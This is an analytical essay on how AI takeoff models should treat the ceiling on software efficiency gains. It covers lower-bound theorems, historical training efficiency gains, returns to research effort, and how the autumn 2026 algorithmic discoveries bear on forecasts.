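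Kaplan's figures are some evidence that data is important at the largest scale. If the best models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, growth in training runs can't explain much of their improvement, and neither can innovations that help only when runs grow. Epoch AI had already observed that abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Better methods for training a model after it has learned to predict text could also explain this.

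Those later methods can have a large effect. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports a larger gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 despite roughly equal errors. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training rewards its successes. These comparisons don't measure how much additional computing the later training took.

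### Which gains a lower bound could have limited

For each kind of innovation, one can look for the lower bound that comes closest to covering it.

| Innovation | Estimated gain | Closest lower bound | Why the bound doesn't limit the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (transformer) | 352-fold at 2023 scale | Memory needed to reproduce a text | It doesn't cover how fast a model learns |
| Optimizer | Less than twofold | Gradients needed to reach a flat point | A flat point need not predict well |
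| Data selection | 12-fold at small scale | Random examples needed to learn a rule | Developers choose the examples |
| Distillation | 30- to 40-fold for DistilBERT | The same | A better model supplies the answers |
| Numerical precision | Up to 4.4-fold from 16 to 8 bits | Multiplications in an exact matrix product | Developers accept rounding |
| Post-training methods | Usually 5- to 30-fold each | None | |
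| Reasoning before answering | About tenfold | None | |

One can't multiply these gains together, because they refer to different scales, starting points and measures of ability. But the shares of the 22,000-fold gain give a rough total. About 81% of that gain came from changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified, and no known lower bound would have ruled out any of them. The remaining 19% is unexplained, and better data may account for much of it. In Patel and Han's breakdown, no part of the gain comes from doing the same computation with fewer operations.

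The transformer shows most clearly why theorems about individual operations would have been a poor guide to efficiency gains. An LSTM does the same amount of work for every token, while attention does more work per token as the text gets longer. If the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. Developers still gained the most by switching to the transformer, because it learned much more from each operation. A 2012 proof that no program could run an LSTM with less than half the usual arithmetic would still hold, but it would not have limited the largest gain of the following decade, which came from replacing the LSTM.

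Lower bounds are nearly absent from this account partly because researchers usually measure efficiency by counting arithmetic operations, which leaves out improvements that perform the same operations in less time. Lower bounds apply more directly to those improvements. FlashAttention is the best example, since it moves about as little data as any program that computes all the attention scores can. Gundlach and colleagues don't count its effect, because it saves time and energy without reducing the arithmetic.

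DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, combined a mixture of experts, a compressed form of attention and low-precision numbers at full scale. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Josephson, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Of the three techniques, only lowering numerical precision has an obvious limit.

Some of the gains in the table would also contribute less to an explosion than their size suggests. Distillation requires a better model to learn from, so it can't by itself produce the first model at a new level of capability. Reasoning before answering reduces the computing needed for training but increases the computing needed for each answer. If a model has to write ten times as much text to solve a problem, a fixed stock of chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of it.

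### The record of classical algorithms

Progress looks different when the task stays fixed. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than a thousand research papers to trace the progress of 113 families of algorithms, such as those for sorting or finding shortest paths. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm. Another 14% had improved enormously, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with a much faster one.

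The share of the families that had improved faster than computer hardware rose with input size, from 18% for inputs of a thousand items to 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. Sherry and Thompson calculated these percentages from growth rates, which leave out constant factors, so the figures may exaggerate what users gained.

An algorithm family can stop improving without having reached a limit. Comparison sorting has reached its limit, but all-pairs shortest paths had also gone decades without a better exponent before an AI system found one in October 2026.

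If AI training followed this pattern, a forecaster might expect long periods of little progress and an occasional large jump. Gundlach and colleagues' results fit that description fairly well, since one architecture, the transformer, accounts for most of the gain and many small changes added little. The transformer's advantage also grows with the size of the training run, just as a classical algorithm whose running time grows more slowly has a larger advantage on larger inputs.

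The analogy fails at the end point, because progress in a family of classical algorithms stops when it reaches its lower bound, whereas an architecture that can't improve any further may be replaced by another.

Past gains in AI training efficiency therefore set a minimum for the software ceiling but no maximum. If the 22,000-fold estimate is right, the ceiling for large training runs was at least four orders of magnitude above 2012 software. For runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give hardware in ten years.

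Some of these gains can't happen again. Developers could correct the balance between parameters and text only once, and Patel and Han note that filtering a fixed body of text has limited benefit. Further gains from data would then depend on text that models write themselves, and they didn't test how far that can replace new human writing. But they mention the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could make much of this kind of progress by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and keeping the selections that work best.

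## How the uncertainty should enter a takeoff model

Neither past gains nor known theorems show how much further AI software can improve, but every takeoff model includes an assumption about it. The few theorems that give definite numbers concern single operations, so a modeler first has to work out what such a limit implies for a whole system.

### When a bound on one operation limits the whole

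Suppose an operation takes up a share f of a system's computation, and a theorem rules out reducing that operation's computation by more than a factor of B. Even if everything else required no computation, the operation would still require f/B of the original total. The system's total computation therefore can't fall by more than a factor of B/f. For products of matrices with 4,096 rows, B is 1,024. If these products make up 90% of the computation, the limit is 1,024/0.9, or about 1,140.

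Reaching that limit would require the other 10% of the cost to disappear. If that 10% stayed the same, the whole system would become only 9.9 times as efficient. If researchers cut it by a factor of 100, the system would become about 530 times as efficient. But no theorem limits how far they can reduce it, so B/f is the only proven limit.

A 1,140-fold gain is just over ten doublings. If this were the ceiling on all software progress, it would rule out Davidson and Houlden's entire range, which starts at a millionfold, but would still allow the roughly 300-fold gain that Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration requires.

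However, the limit holds only while the system has to perform the same products. If developers find an equally capable design that needs u times fewer of them, the limit rises to u × B/f. For example, if a mixture-of-experts model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token and performs as well as the full model, the limit rises to about 11,400. For the limit to allow a millionfold gain, u would have to be about 880. That is a large reduction, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers alone brought an estimated 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023.

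B/f is therefore the wrong number for the software ceiling. A modeler can still use it by splitting software efficiency, S, into two factors, one for performing given computations with less compute and one for getting more capability out of each computation. The theorem limits only the first factor. To limit S as a whole, someone would have to prove that the *task* requires large matrix products, for example by showing how to multiply matrices with any system that does the task. Nobody has proved anything like this for writing code or designing experiments.

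Even a firm limit on efficiency wouldn't necessarily limit intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that models in which AI systems only become more efficient to run describe an explosion of labor. AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter, so Ord regards such models as something of a minimum for what might happen.

### How far the ceiling affects size and duration

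In a simple takeoff model where doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress (λ = 1) and r stays at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(−1/6), or about 0.89, times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take 6.3 times as long as the first, twenty take 8.3 times as long, and forty take 9.1 times as long. Any number of doublings takes less than 9.2 times as long as the first.

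In this model, the ceiling determines how big the explosion gets but has little effect on how long it lasts. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before full automation. If full automation initially speeds up progress eightfold, their middle value, the first doubling takes about 11 days and a thousandfold gain takes 72 days. Raising the ceiling from a millionfold gain to a trillionfold gain lengthens the explosion only from 94 days to 104.

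This result depends on very steep acceleration. Davidson and Houlden's middle value for the combined exponent on labor is 0.3 instead of 1. With that exponent and the same r, a trillionfold gain takes two and a half times as long as a thousandfold one.

The example also assumes that each doubling immediately speeds up the next, with the fortieth taking about three hours. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time for one round of this the generation time, and proves that efficiency can't become infinite in finite time unless generation times shrink toward zero quickly enough. Training runs can take three months or more, so this is a serious restriction.

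Suppose every round lasts as long as the first doubling would have taken, and AI systems benefit from their discoveries only when the round ends. Progress still accelerates, because each round multiplies efficiency by more than the last. But a trillionfold gain now takes twice as many rounds as a thousandfold one:

| Ceiling | λ = 1 | Exponent of 0.3 | λ = 1, fixed rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousand (10 doublings) | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
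| About a million (20 doublings) | 8.3 | 14.7 | 15 |
| About a trillion (40 doublings) | 9.1 | 22.0 | 20 |

The figures give the time to reach the ceiling, as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes, with r constant at 1.2. In every column, the size of the explosion varies by a factor of a billion, but its duration varies by less than a factor of three.

Davidson and Houlden's variant with retraining uses roughly one software doubling in six to shorten training runs, and lets the runs keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates, so it doesn't test the effect of a minimum generation time. A modeler who thinks training or experiments will always take at least a few days should include that minimum separately from the ceiling on software improvement, because it slows an explosion without limiting how far software can eventually improve.

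### What happens when returns fall toward the ceiling

Constant returns right up to the ceiling are unlikely, since the last improvements are probably the hardest to find. Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Applying their rule to the example with λ = 1 gives these results, again in multiples of the first doubling:

| Ceiling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain | Fastest pace, compared with the start |
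|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousand | 162 | Never | 1.2 times |
| About a million | 9.6 | 20 million | 1.3 times |
| About a trillion | 7.3 | 24 | 1.6 times |
| None, r constant | 6.3 | 8.3 | Unlimited |

With a ceiling of a million and a first doubling of 11 days, software would now take more than 600,000 years to make the millionfold gain. That absurd figure comes from combining the rule with λ = 1. With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3, the gain takes about 230 times as long as the first doubling, or seven years, and the last doubling takes two-thirds of that time.

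Falling returns also nearly eliminate the acceleration. With a trillionfold ceiling, the last doubling is 90 times as fast as the first if returns are constant, but the pace never exceeds 1.6 times its starting value if returns fall. Most of the speed in a forecast with falling returns would have to come from the initial jump when AI systems take over the research.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* claims that an intelligence explosion will be "bigger and faster" if effective physical limits are further away. If r stays constant, a more distant ceiling makes the explosion bigger and raises its top speed, but doesn't change how long the first thousandfold gain takes. If r falls as software approaches the ceiling, a more distant ceiling also makes that gain come sooner, because r falls more slowly from the start. Raising the ceiling from a thousandfold to a millionfold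 gain shortens the wait considerably, while raising it further to a trillionfold has little additional effect.

Lower bounds suggest a different way for returns to fall. Suppose software efficiency has a ceiling because one unavoidable operation can't be made to use less compute, while returns on improving everything else stay constant. At first, the operation uses a tiny share of total compute, so it hardly matters. As everything else becomes more efficient, its share grows. When that share is x, making everything else 1% more efficient improves overall efficiency by only (1 − x)%, and software is at a fraction x of its ceiling.

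Cunningham and colleagues include this weakening effect in their condition for a growth spurt. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, it makes the growth rate proportional to

S^(1/6) × (1 − x)^(11/6)

This expression rises until x is 1/12. If the ceiling is a trillion, progress accelerates for about 36 of the 40 doublings and reaches 57 times its starting pace. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, it accelerates for only about seven doublings. So the same ceiling and initial r can produce either a rapid intelligence explosion or hardly any acceleration.

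Returns should fall early if researchers gradually run out of ideas across the whole field. They should stay high and then collapse if a few hard-to-improve operations hold back a system that is otherwise easy to improve. Reporting only a model's distance to its ceiling doesn't show which pattern the model assumes, so modelers should run both versions.

### A point estimate, a distribution or no ceiling

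Some takeoff models include no ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion by what happens to the growth rate as the level of technology goes to infinity. No system with a finite ceiling could literally meet that definition, however fast it improved. Ord defends such equations as descriptions of an early phase. Exponential growth can describe the start of an S-shaped curve very well, and equations with an infinite endpoint might similarly fit over many orders of magnitude before software nears its limit.

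That defense works for some questions, such as whether progress will accelerate next year. In the example with λ = 1 and constant r, leaving out the ceiling barely changes the time to a given gain. But a forecaster can't use a model without a ceiling to predict how capable AI systems will be when the explosion ends, because nothing in the model ends it.

A takeoff model that uses a point estimate of the ceiling at least produces a definite answer. Davidson and colleagues put the ceiling at about 13 orders of magnitude, and the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range is 11. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the ceiling "very far" from current levels. It estimates that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, and that people are also far from the ceiling. Its agreement with the other two estimates adds little, because all three start from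 the same comparison with human learning.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also distinguishes the ceiling from the point where progress stalls. Matching human learning would take a 100,000-fold gain in software, or 16.6 doublings. If the explosion were equally likely to stop at any doubling before that, it would last 8.3 doublings on average, a gain of only about 300-fold. A modeler who forecasts that software will reach the ceiling assumes that nothing else stops it first.

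A distribution can express ignorance about the ceiling, but a narrow one rules out possibilities that nobody has refuted. Here is what several treatments imply about where the ceiling lies. The range from two to 20 orders of magnitude is only an illustration, and within each of the two ranges, every order of magnitude is equally likely.

| Treatment | Chance of at least a million | Chance of at least 10¹² | Chance of at least 10¹⁸ |
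|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate of 10¹¹ | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 to 20 orders of magnitude | 78% | 44% | 11% |
| No ceiling | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for the ceiling on efficiency gains may matter more than raising the top, which has been the main focus of discussion. They give no chance to a ceiling below a million, although they note that no recorded gain in training efficiency comes close to that. In the example with falling returns, lowering the ceiling from a million to a thousand makes a thousandfold gain take 17 times as long, whereas raising it to a trillion saves only about a quarter of the time.

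One variant of the simulation starts before full automation, when software is further from its limit, so it uses a ceiling of 9 to 19 orders of magnitude and raises the middle value of r to 1.7. The probability of compressing at least three years of progress into one rises only from 56% to 59%, while the probability of compressing at least ten years nearly doubles, from 17% to 32%. Because the variant changes r and the ceiling together, these results don't separate their effects.

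Averages are a poor way to report such results. If the ceiling ranges from six to 16 orders of magnitude, its middle value is 10¹¹ but its average is about 4 × 10¹⁴, because the largest values dominate the average. Widening the range to between two and 20 leaves the middle value unchanged and multiplies the average by more than 5,000. A modeler should report the probability of passing particular levels, and show the forecast separately for ceilings of a thousand, a million and a trillion.

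A reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that the forecast depends almost entirely on the chosen inputs, and that estimating the ceiling means assuming answers to open questions about intelligence and computation. This is a good reason not to trust any single probability from the model, but a weaker reason not to build the model, since the calculations above show which assumptions matter even if nobody knows the ceiling.

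### Whether missing lower bounds suggest large gains

No theorem places the software ceiling below a millionfold or even a trillionfold, but this doesn't mean that gains of that size are probably available. The reader who asked Davidson why the gains couldn't be as large as physical limits allow came close to concluding that it does.

The best argument for expecting large gains is that supposed limits on algorithms have repeatedly turned out to be wrong. In October 2026, AI systems beat the conjectured minimum running times for 3SUM, shortest paths and satisfiability. Proven limits on particular methods can also mislead, as those on the laser method did for matrix multiplication.

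The lack of strong proven lower bounds is only weak evidence that software is far from its limit, because such bounds are so hard to prove that they would probably be missing even if the limit were near. Suppose that if the limit were near, mathematicians would have had a 1% chance of proving it by now. If it were far away, they would have had no chance, because the claim would be false. The absence of a proof then multiplies the odds in favor of a distant limit by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Even a 10% chance of a proof would raise those odds by only a ninth.

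Matrix multiplication shows how little a modeler could infer from the missing bound. In mid-2026, the exponent could still have been anywhere from 2, which Alman and Li (2026) said was often conjectured, to 2.371, the exponent of the best known algorithm. It turned out to be 2.25, about a third of the way from 2.371 to 2. A model would therefore have been wrong to assume either that the whole gap was available or that the best algorithm was nearly optimal.

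One example can't establish a rule, and there is no reason to expect the software ceiling to lie a third of the way along any particular gap. The lack of a theorem shouldn't change the estimate, which should rest on other evidence, including the comparison with human learning and the record of past gains. Davidson cites that record in reply to the critical reader. Ten orders of magnitude is more than many technologies have ever gained in efficiency and is comparable to the gain over the whole history of computing hardware, so Davidson thinks r could well fall below 1 somewhere along the way, even if it starts higher.

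### What autumn 2026 should change

The results of autumn 2026 affect several inputs to a takeoff model differently. They are strong evidence that AI systems can do research well. Experts had spent decades on some of these problems, and many believed that the algorithms AI systems found could not exist. A modeler should respond mainly by expecting AI systems to automate research sooner, or to speed it up more once they do. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion twice as fast but no bigger.

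The evidence is still indirect, because a proof is much quicker to check than a new training method. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to make faster progress on tasks that are easy to check, and warn that improvements in narrow abilities may not carry over to broader ones. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a comparison from April 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

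The case for raising r is weaker. A stronger researcher gets more done, but r measures how much each *further* doubling of effort achieves. AI systems might have found so much so quickly because they search in ways that people don't, and so could make fairly easy discoveries that people had missed. Returns would then look excellent until those discoveries ran out, though they might stay high if each better system brought more within easy reach. A burst of discoveries over a few months isn't enough evidence to tell these cases apart.

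Faster progress is evidence of higher returns only if research effort hasn't grown even faster. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be tripling every year, which gives an r of 1. But they had no data on what companies spend on AI labor, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort was growing ninefold a year, the same progress would imply an r of only 0.5.

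The direct effect on the ceiling is close to zero. The new algorithms save nothing at the sizes AI systems use, so they haven't revealed any usable room for improvement. The lower bound Maier describes slightly reduces the room for improvement, but only in the factor of S that comes from performing the same products with less compute.

These results give forecasters an indirect reason to widen their range for the ceiling in both directions without changing their central estimate. Experts were too pessimistic about 3SUM and satisfiability, and too optimistic about matrix multiplication. If their judgment was unreliable on precisely defined problems with decades of research behind them, it is probably even less reliable on how far learning can improve on the brain.

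### Observations that would move the estimate

The most useful data for estimating r would be a company's efficiency gains alongside its spending on researchers, experiments and AI labor. If effort doubled several times and each doubling brought less improvement than the last, r would be falling. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report these quantities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labor and computing for experiments. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

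Estimating the ceiling requires different evidence. One warning sign would be an operation with a proven limit taking up a growing share of computing over several generations of models, despite researchers' efforts to eliminate it. Matrix products already dominate the arithmetic, but developers keep finding ways to use fewer of them or compute them at lower precision. If those savings stopped, B/f would start to look like a real limit.

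A new theorem could also lower the ceiling if it gave the minimum computation that any design needs for a well-defined ability, such as predicting a specified kind of text to a given accuracy. The bound would have to include the constant factor.

Faster practical algorithms would be evidence that software has more room to improve. A multiplication scheme that halved the time for matrices with 4,096 rows on existing chips, at acceptable accuracy, should change a takeoff forecast more than all the refutations of October 2026. So should a system that learned to do a researcher's job with about 10²⁴ operations, the estimate for a human lifetime. Such a system would show that software can close the gap between AI training and human learning, and the pace of improvement afterward would be the first direct evidence of how far learning can improve on the brain.

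Until then, Davidson thinks a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate of the ceiling. The interviews would help only if the experts judged each source of improvement separately and gave reasons for both a lower and an upper limit.
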